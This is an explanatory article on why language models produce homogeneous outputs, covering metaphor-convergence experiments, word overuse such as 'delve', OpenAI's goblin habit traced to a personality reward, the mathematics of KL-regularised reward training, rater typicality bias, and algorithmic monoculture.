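| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The requests that produced the most uniform answers after one stage mostly did so after the next too, with rank correlations between 0.870 and 0.994. Later stages therefore made the answers more alike without much changing which requests had a stock answer. For Tülu 3, though, preference training increased uniformity by nearly 0.1, which is more than the "modest" increase the paper describes.

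The comparison excludes base models because they need special prompts to give coherent answers, so it can't show whether instruction tuning created the similarity or whether it already existed. To separate these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves and controlled the training data.

One experiment used metaphors, which describe a topic through an image, as in "time is a river". The training set had about 950 general examples and 30 that taught the model how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used images that might influence the answers. The tuned model still favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the answers.

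The researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the new example used the image that was already most popular, that image's share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most popular image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. The researchers also tried examples that described time as a sandwich and hope as ice cream eaten after a breakup, written in reply to the same request they used in the test. After going through these examples 14 times, the model still did not adopt the food images and kept writing about rivers.

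Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their next experiment doesn't fully support that. The sandwich metaphor took hold with five to seven copies in the training data, while the river metaphor needed only one. Five copies are about 0.5% of such a small training set. The researchers consider even one copy a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their later training. That is a fair point about those answers, but it doesn't rule out a name or phrase getting into a model through repetition. The experiment shows that an unlikely image needs more examples than a likely one.

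They also looked for the favourites directly in base models. Given only the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models produced a wide range of images, including a worm and a rubber band. The researchers then added a chatbot-like opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the same words. With this opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%, as did Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 76%. For hope, Qwen3's most common image was a lighthouse, at 34%.

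A few words of context were therefore enough to make a base model sound like a tuned one. However, the context also affected which metaphor the model chose. In another version of the test, the prompt listed three metaphors before asking for one about time. Llama chose a river or a thief 99% of the time after three well-worn examples, but only 29% of the time after three less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle. The results with well-worn examples are weak evidence of a preference, because the model could have been just continuing a list of clichés. The version with the friendly greeting is stronger evidence, because it contains no metaphors to imitate.

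Llama's favourite metaphors also changed between the base model and the tuned one. Time was still a river and doubt a shadow, but nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph, language from a bridge to a map, and hope from a light to a compass. Tuning seems to select one of several candidate metaphors rather than bring out a single hidden preference.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* covers five topics and one tuned model, and metaphors could be unusual in having so many ready-made answers. But a different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to suggest a higher budget when the question mentions a high number. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. The tuned models'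 biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data.

However, the base models barely showed some of these biases before tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion distorts judgments of logic, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 with its original tuning and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50, where zero means no bias. Instruction tuning seems to have produced the visible bias, and the base model seems to have determined its direction. The researchers mostly used a tuning method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged, which could have exaggerated the influence of pretraining, but they got similar results from two other base models that had gone through full tuning.

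### Evidence that later training adds them

The evidence that quirks enter after pretraining is strongest for individual words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the finished assistant, write the second halves. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the assistant's. "Nuanced" increased even more, by over 8,000%, but the base model had used it only once or twice in 2.3 million words, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

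The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the people who wrote the abstracts. Both versions continued the same texts, so the difference can't come from the subject or the kind of document. Juzek and Ward attribute the difference to preference training, partly because people in a separate experiment slightly preferred abstracts with more of these words. But the assistant had also gone through instruction tuning, and comparing only the base model and the final assistant can't separate the effects of the two stages.

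Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, comes to the opposite conclusion from a comparison that includes the same pair of models. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 essays from each of 13 models, and divided each count by the feature's rate in a large collection of human text. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as people do. In four pairs of base and tuned models, the average ratio did not differ significantly:

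| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra takes this to mean that later training does not cause the typical AI style, but the data don't support that conclusion. In three of the four pairs the average ratio more than doubled, and for OLMo it rose thirteenfold. These changes are not statistically significant because the 24 ratios behind each average vary so widely. The tuned OLMo used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human text did, and this feature accounts for more than four fifths of its average of 105. With so much spread, the test would miss almost any difference, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence that base and tuned models are the same.

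The paper's explanation for the style is more useful than its test. The human collection includes every kind of document, while the 15 prompts all asked for essays on subjects like remote work and climate change. Essays have more headings and conclusions than text in general, so a model that imitated human essays perfectly would still seem to overuse headings. Mahapatra calls this mismatch context shift, and adds that a model that has started a feature like a list will probably continue it. Mahapatra has not tested this explanation directly, and it can't account for the 814 words in the medical abstracts, where the context was the same for both models.

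For variety as a whole, the most detailed evidence is from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They followed OLMo 3 7B along three routes from the same base model and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. As a measure of variety they used the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, which is one minus their pairwise similarity. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety:

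| Route | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think model learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model as it stood after instruction tuning, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference training then removed much of that gain. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost very little variety.

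Some of the loss in variety was an improvement. A base model's answers to a mathematics problem vary more partly because more of them are wrong. When only correct answers are compared, 57% to 64% of the fall in variety remains in mathematics, but less than 10% remains in one of the coding tests. Wrong answers can't explain the loss in stories, where the Think and Instruct models lost more than 60% of the base model's variety. However, a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. It did not prefer RL-Zero's stories to the base model's, so RL-Zero's stories may be varied only because it had never learned to write a story on request.

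In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) blames preference training instead. Liu asked models each factual question ten times and counted how often all ten answers were essentially the same. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0% of questions in the base model and 28.5% in the finished assistant. In a family of models based on Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after preference training. Tülu 3 reached only 0.5% after all its training, so the effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. The measured rate also depends on what counts as the same answer. In Liu's main test, it was 40% when the method compared pairs of words and 79% when it compared meanings.

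### Which findings fit together

Much of the disagreement over which training stage is responsible disappears if each result applies only to the models it came from. Preference training caused most of the loss of variety in Liu's Mistral models, while instruction tuning caused most of it in OLMo's Think model, which learned from only two teachers. Liu's conclusion that preference training and not instruction tuning causes the loss can't be true in general, because the Think model lost 62% of its variety before preference training began.

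The metaphor experiments and the OLMo measurements are also compatible. In both, a base model's output was varied when the model simply continued a text. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of that variety disappears in training, and Fortier and colleagues showed that some of it disappears as soon as the model starts to sound like an assistant. A preference can be present in the base model and still have little effect until later training makes the assistant the model's normal role.

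This could plausibly explain Elias too. The lighthouse may have been an easy image for models to settle on, like the river, and needed few examples to become common. The name Elara, which hardly appears in published novels, would have needed repetition, like the sandwich, and the later training data provided it. Nobody has tested this, but one could do so by removing the 3,053 stories from OLMo's data, repeating the later training and counting how often lighthouses appear in the model's stories.

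Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied instruction data would help much, while Karouzos and colleagues recommend using examples from more sources. The OLMo results partly support both positions. Broader data restored variety after instruction tuning, but the Instruct model still ended up slightly less varied than the Think model (34% against 38%). The Instruct model had started from the Think model, so no one knows what broader data would have done from the beginning.

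The base model is also an imperfect record of what a model learned from people. The base versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 all date from after ChatGPT's release, and their pretraining data probably includes text written by chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to behave like an assistant. If so, a preference that seems to come from pretraining may come from another model's later training.

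One of Mahapatra's results fits this suspicion. Pythia 410M was trained on a text collection published in 2020, before chatbots were common, and its average ratio was 1.13, close to the human rate. The other base models ranged from 2.94 to 12.39. The difference may have other causes, though. Pythia is by far the smallest of these models, and Mahapatra compared it with its own training data but had to use that same collection as a stand-in for the data of Llama and Mistral. A fairer test would be to train two base models that differ only in whether their data includes text from after 2022, and ask both for a story.

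## How reward training strengthens a small preference

A model's habit may remain rare, whatever its origin, until training rewards it. OpenAI has described in detail how this happened with its models' habit of mentioning goblins, which persisted through the company's first attempts to remove it.

### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. According to OpenAI, the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

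GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of goblins. A second investigation found that most of them came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response with it as without it.

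The instructions explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was also responsible, because mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure does not measure how much higher the scores were.

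This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But the researchers found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them, so a reward for one personality had produced a general habit.

OpenAI thinks that training the model on its own answers strengthened the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for instruction tuning, which taught the model to write about goblins even without the reward. When the researchers searched GPT-5.5's tuning examples, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The examples also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

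OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

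As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction became public before the explanation did. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in a file OpenAI had posted earlier the same week.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing but incomplete. The company had the reward scores and could watch the habit grow during training, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. But it doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. It also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, or why the model wrote about goblins in the first place.

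### How a small reward becomes a habit

If a high reward were all that mattered in training, a model could lose much of what it had learned earlier. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers y that the model in training gives. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

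For any given request, one set of probabilities achieves the best balance between reward and penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The reward for answer y is r(y), and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. If p stands for the probabilities on the right-hand side, the quantity to maximise equals β × (log Z − KL(π ‖ p)). Only the KL term depends on the model in training. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals p.

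Dividing the probabilities of two answers, a and b, gets rid of Z:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, these answers earn 0.1 more reward than the rest, and β is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The odds go from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so goblins appear in about 6.9% of answers.

A reward advantage of 0.1 is very small. Developers usually convert between rewards and people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is:

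P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

With an advantage of 0.1, raters would choose the goblin answer 52.5% of the time. Someone reading their choices would probably not notice any preference.

The result depends heavily on β. With the same advantage and the same 1% starting rate, the formula gives:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with a goblin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
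| 0.05 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that equal steps in reward produce exponential differences in probability. With a β of 0.001, they argue, effectively only one answer remains. They conclude that a loss of variety can be the correct solution to the problem the developer set, rather than a sign that training went wrong.

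The formula also implies that this kind of reward training preserves any preference in the base model that doesn't affect the reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by exp(0), which is 1, so it doesn't change. A model that starts out writing nine lighthouse stories for every bakery story will still do so after training if both kinds earn the same reward, whatever the value of β.

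Reusing a model's answers can compound the effect. Suppose the developer trains a new model to imitate the one that mentions goblins in 6.9% of its answers, and the imitation is perfect, so the rate stays the same. If the new model then becomes the reference for another round with the same reward, the odds go up 7.4-fold again, and goblins appear in about 36% of answers. A third round raises the rate to 80%. This example greatly simplifies OpenAI's loop, and the company has not published the numbers needed to check it. In practice, imitation may also reduce variety on its own. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds such a loss with one method in which a model learns from its own output.

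### A preference for familiar text

The goblin reward was a mistake in one part of one company's training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general problem, typicality bias, in which human raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

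A base model's probabilities provide a rough measure of how familiar a text is, because the model has learned them from a huge amount of writing. The researchers therefore split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

The first part is how good the answer really is. The second is a bonus for typical answers, and α is the weight raters give it. (The full equation has a noise term too, but it cancels out.) Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

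π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The power appears because exp((α/β) × log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). If raters have any typicality bias, γ is greater than 1, and training makes likely answers even more likely.

For example, the reference model might tell three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, then γ is 3, so each probability is cubed, giving 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing these by their total, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 5%. Without the bias, equally good jokes would have kept their original probabilities.

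Measuring raters' preferences better would not solve this, since a perfect reward model would fully reproduce their bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and adds that such effects persist as preference data grows. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt rather than the training.

### Evidence that raters have this bias

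The researchers tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate how probable each answer was. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, both far too large to be due to chance.

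The table of results in *Verbalized Sampling* implies that an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for differences in correctness gave slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both easier to predict and more helpful than a rambling one, and the analysis would count a preference for it as typicality bias. The analysis also doesn't adjust for length. The theory predicts a positive α, but part of that α may reflect good judgment.

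The researchers also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence, because the test doesn't control for correctness at all. Only two of the datasets contain purely human judgments, while a third uses GPT-4's preferences and the fourth mixes sources.

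The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. Putting 0.57 into the formula with a β of 0.05 would give a γ of 12.4, but for answers of 200 tokens, the 0.57 has to be divided by 200, which lowers γ to about 1.06. A γ of 1.06 would hardly affect a choice between three jokes with similar probabilities, but it could still matter for long texts, whose probabilities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports a power as high as 3.

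Models now do much of the judging that people used to do, so it matters whether they share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each version wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The study measured a story's predictability by its average surprise per token under a base model from the other family.

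Training made the stories more predictable, but nearly all of the change came with instruction tuning. Compared with the base model's stories, OLMo-2's were 9.2% less surprising after instruction tuning and 7.0% less surprising after preference training. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9% and 24.0%. Typicality bias should have made the stories even more predictable during preference training, but by this measure it didn't. The stories did become more predictable to models from the same family after preference training, so that stage had still made their style more distinctive.

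When the models judged which of two stories was better, training did not increase any model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point over the base model's, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most dissimilar pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and the order in which they appeared. The judges also became unreliable when asked which story was more creative. After instruction tuning, Zephyr chose a version with its words shuffled over the original 87% of the time.

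These results come from small models and only ten prompts, and they don't cover human raters. But they make it less likely that model judges increasingly prefer predictable text during their training. A developer who replaces people with such judges may get longer stories instead of more typical ones.

### Whether raters taught models to "delve"

The best-known verbal habit of chatbots is using the word "delve", and one popular explanation is that human raters liked such words. The difference between Llama's base model and the finished assistant is consistent with this explanation but can't show what raters prefer, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment that imitated preference training.

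The researchers had the Llama assistant write 500 versions of each of 50 medical abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by how many of the assistant's favourite words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more from the base model to the assistant. They then selected 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract that were similar in length.

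AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and chose the version they preferred. Juzek and Ward excluded careless or hurried work, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the words the assistant uses unusually often 52.4% of the time.

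In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.096, almost the same as in the goblin example. With a β of about 0.03, that advantage could be enough to produce the 29-fold increase in "underscore" between Llama's two versions. This assumes that a single word accounted for the whole preference, which is generous because the texts differed in many words.

It is less certain that the preference is real. Juzek and Ward report a significant result (p < 0.01), but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant gave many. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing the average preference with zero instead of with 50%, which would mean no preference. The average is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and chance would produce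 a difference that large about one time in eight.

The experiment also didn't test "delve". The word had become notorious, so the researchers removed every version that contained it or any of 20 other well-known AI words. They kept "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most in the assistant's writing, and the participants seem to have disliked it. Participants chose the high-scoring version in 46.6% of cases when it contained "nuanced" and in 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have noticed the word, as they do "delve". If so, raters who worked before chatbots made these words famous might have reacted differently.

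It is also unclear why raters would like such words. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English, but Juzek and Ward note that follow-up research has not confirmed this. Younger people might prefer words that were already becoming more popular, or raters who skim unfamiliar text might treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. Inattention was common in Juzek and Ward's experiment, where they excluded 158 of the 400 participants for failing trick questions that told them which button to click.

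Human feedback is therefore a plausible cause of the overuse of words like "delve", and the formula shows how a barely visible preference could have a large effect. Testing this directly would require the ratings that OpenAI used for its early chatbots, or two models that differ only in their preference training.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula gives the best set of probabilities for each request separately, so a reward that applies only to requests with the Nerdy instructions should leave answers to all other requests unchanged. In a real model, the same internal numbers produce every answer, so a change that helps with one kind of request can affect the rest. The formula leaves out this effect, and the spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy personality is a clear example of it.

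Because of this sharing, a real model also can't match the ideal probabilities exactly, and Dymetman shows that the approximation it settles on may reduce variety further. His toy example uses a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as in mathematics or coding. There are three correct answers, which the ideal model gives 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One imperfect model comes close to those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives the same correct answer 88% of the time and is wrong only 2% of the time. With a small enough β, the second model scores higher on the training objective, even though it has lost most of the variety.

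Some developers have dropped the penalty when training models in long reasoning. A model that always gives the same correct answer then earns the same reward as one that gives many different correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the very goal of maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes. In its analysis of idealised learning, the gap between the log-probabilities of two outcomes changes steadily as training continues. A penalty works against this pressure but doesn't remove it, so the result depends on how carefully the developer sets β.

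Real training also stops after a limited number of steps, often well before it reaches the optimum, and a very rare habit may never be rewarded at all. If a model mentions goblins in one answer per million and trains on 100,000 of its own answers, it will probably never produce a goblin for the reward to favour, even though the formula would still multiply the odds. The examples in instruction tuning matter so much partly because they can make a habit common enough to appear and be rewarded in later training.

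## Why many users and many models end up with similar answers

A habit that training has strengthened in a model reaches everyone who uses it, while the habits of separate writers largely cancel out across a big group. A short formula shows how much a shared model reduces this cancelling.

### Why a shared preference survives averaging

Suppose N people each estimate what a repair should cost. Their errors have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is:

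σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

The variance of the sum of the N errors consists of N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing it by N² gives the formula.

With σ = 1 and a million people, the standard deviation of the average is 0.001 if ρ = 0 and about 0.32 if ρ = 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million people is therefore no more accurate than the average of ten independent people, and adding another million would hardly help.

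If everyone asks the same model for a price estimate, each person's error is partly their own and partly the model's. Their own errors go in different directions and cancel out in the average, but the model's error goes the same way for everybody, so it remains however many people take part. A shared bias also persists when there is no correct answer. Parents' tastes in names vary, but if they all take advice from a model that leans towards vowels, that lean will show up in a generation's names.

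### When a better shared tool makes everyone worse off

A shared tool can also do harm when its users compete. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the quality of everyone's decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgment.

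In a small example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one good and two useless. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm's own recruiters rank the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%, independently of the other firm's recruiters. A vendor's algorithm does better, at 55%, 25% and 20%, but gives every customer the same ranking.

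| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 40.6% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 44.4% with the algorithm, 39.1% without |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% |

Each firm improves its chances by buying the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The shared ranking puts the good applicant last 20% of the time, and then both firms miss her. With separate recruiters, the firm that chooses second can still pick her if the first passes her over, so both miss her only 18.75% of the time.

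Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires after its competitor must do better when the competitor chose less accurately. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

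The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit was about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In an example with two firms, the loss was about 4%. An algorithm much more accurate than the recruiters would improve hiring even if every firm used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates a limit on the possible losses in a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

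Writers who use chatbots are sometimes in the same position as these firms. A model may suggest a better title than a novelist would have thought of, but the title is worth less if a thousand other novelists get it too.

### People whom every system rejects

Monoculture might also harm the people being judged. An applicant whom one employer's software misjudges can try elsewhere, unless the other employers use the same software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this risk by comparing how often all the systems fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

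H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' separate failure rates

If three lenders each wrongly turn down 20% of applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will wrongly turn down the same 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). H is the actual share turned down by all three divided by this expected share. If the actual share is 4%, H is 5. If all three lenders use one system, the actual share is 20% and H is 25.

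The researchers tested whether shared training data raises H. In one test, they used US census records to train separate models to predict whether people had a job, what they earned relative to the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. The error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Comparing racial groups revealed little of it either, because the shared failures fell on particular individuals.

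Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on the same pretrained model had a lower H than classifiers trained from scratch on the same photographs of celebrities. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the broader pretraining data kept the classifiers from learning the peculiarities of the photographs.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that exclusion from jobs does not work this way. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theory.) They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates and the rankings are completely random, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third either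 way.

This reply is convincing for jobs, but less so for loans, where a lender can approve everyone above a certain score. Separate systems would then approve more people in total, including some who can't repay. Hedden and Raghavan think a loss of information is the stronger objection to monoculture. Firms that share one algorithm lose the information that several different ones would have provided, and may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

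For language models, the evidence suggests that it is uncommon for all of them to reject the same person. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models' predictions were similar, but few people received a bad outcome from every model. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

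### Whether it helps to use several companies' models

The averaging formula also shows what users could gain by spreading out over different models. If a very large number of people divide evenly among M models, the variance of their average error approaches:

ρ₁σ²/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ₂σ²

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between two users of the same model, and ρ₂ is the correlation between users of different models. If σ = 1, ρ₁ = 0.1 and everyone uses the same model, the standard deviation is 0.32. Four unrelated models (ρ₂ = 0) would halve it to 0.16, but if ρ₂ = 0.08, four models would reduce it only to 0.29.

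The benefit therefore depends on how much the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* used 100 open-ended requests, chosen from 26,070 extracted from real conversations with ChatGPT. It sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models and describes 25 of the models in detail. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, averaged 0.81, and their advertisements for an iPhone case shared whole phrases.

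These numbers are cosines between vectors, so they can't serve as ρ in the formula. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are a poor baseline because they don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers from the same model, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so the models do repeat some ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

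Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Among answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% did. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other subjects would probably produce less agreement. People might also choose a river, which has been a common image for time since ancient Greece. The researchers tried to collect human metaphors for comparison, but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a chatbot.

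Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do have a human comparison. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, another for a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and the third for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they used seven models from different companies and measured the average distance between two respondents' answers, which is one minus the cosine:

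| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on every test, though individually they were about as original. Differences in format don't explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers compared only one-word uses (0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people). People who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common gave answers about as varied as those of the 102 participants, so secret chatbot use probably didn't distort the comparison.

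Using models from different companies barely made the answers more varied. On a longer list of objects, the average distance was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the best score, raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

*Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in a journal in March 2026, is the best evidence that different companies' models share ideas as well as phrasing. The study used short word tests and covered only seven models, all from 2024.

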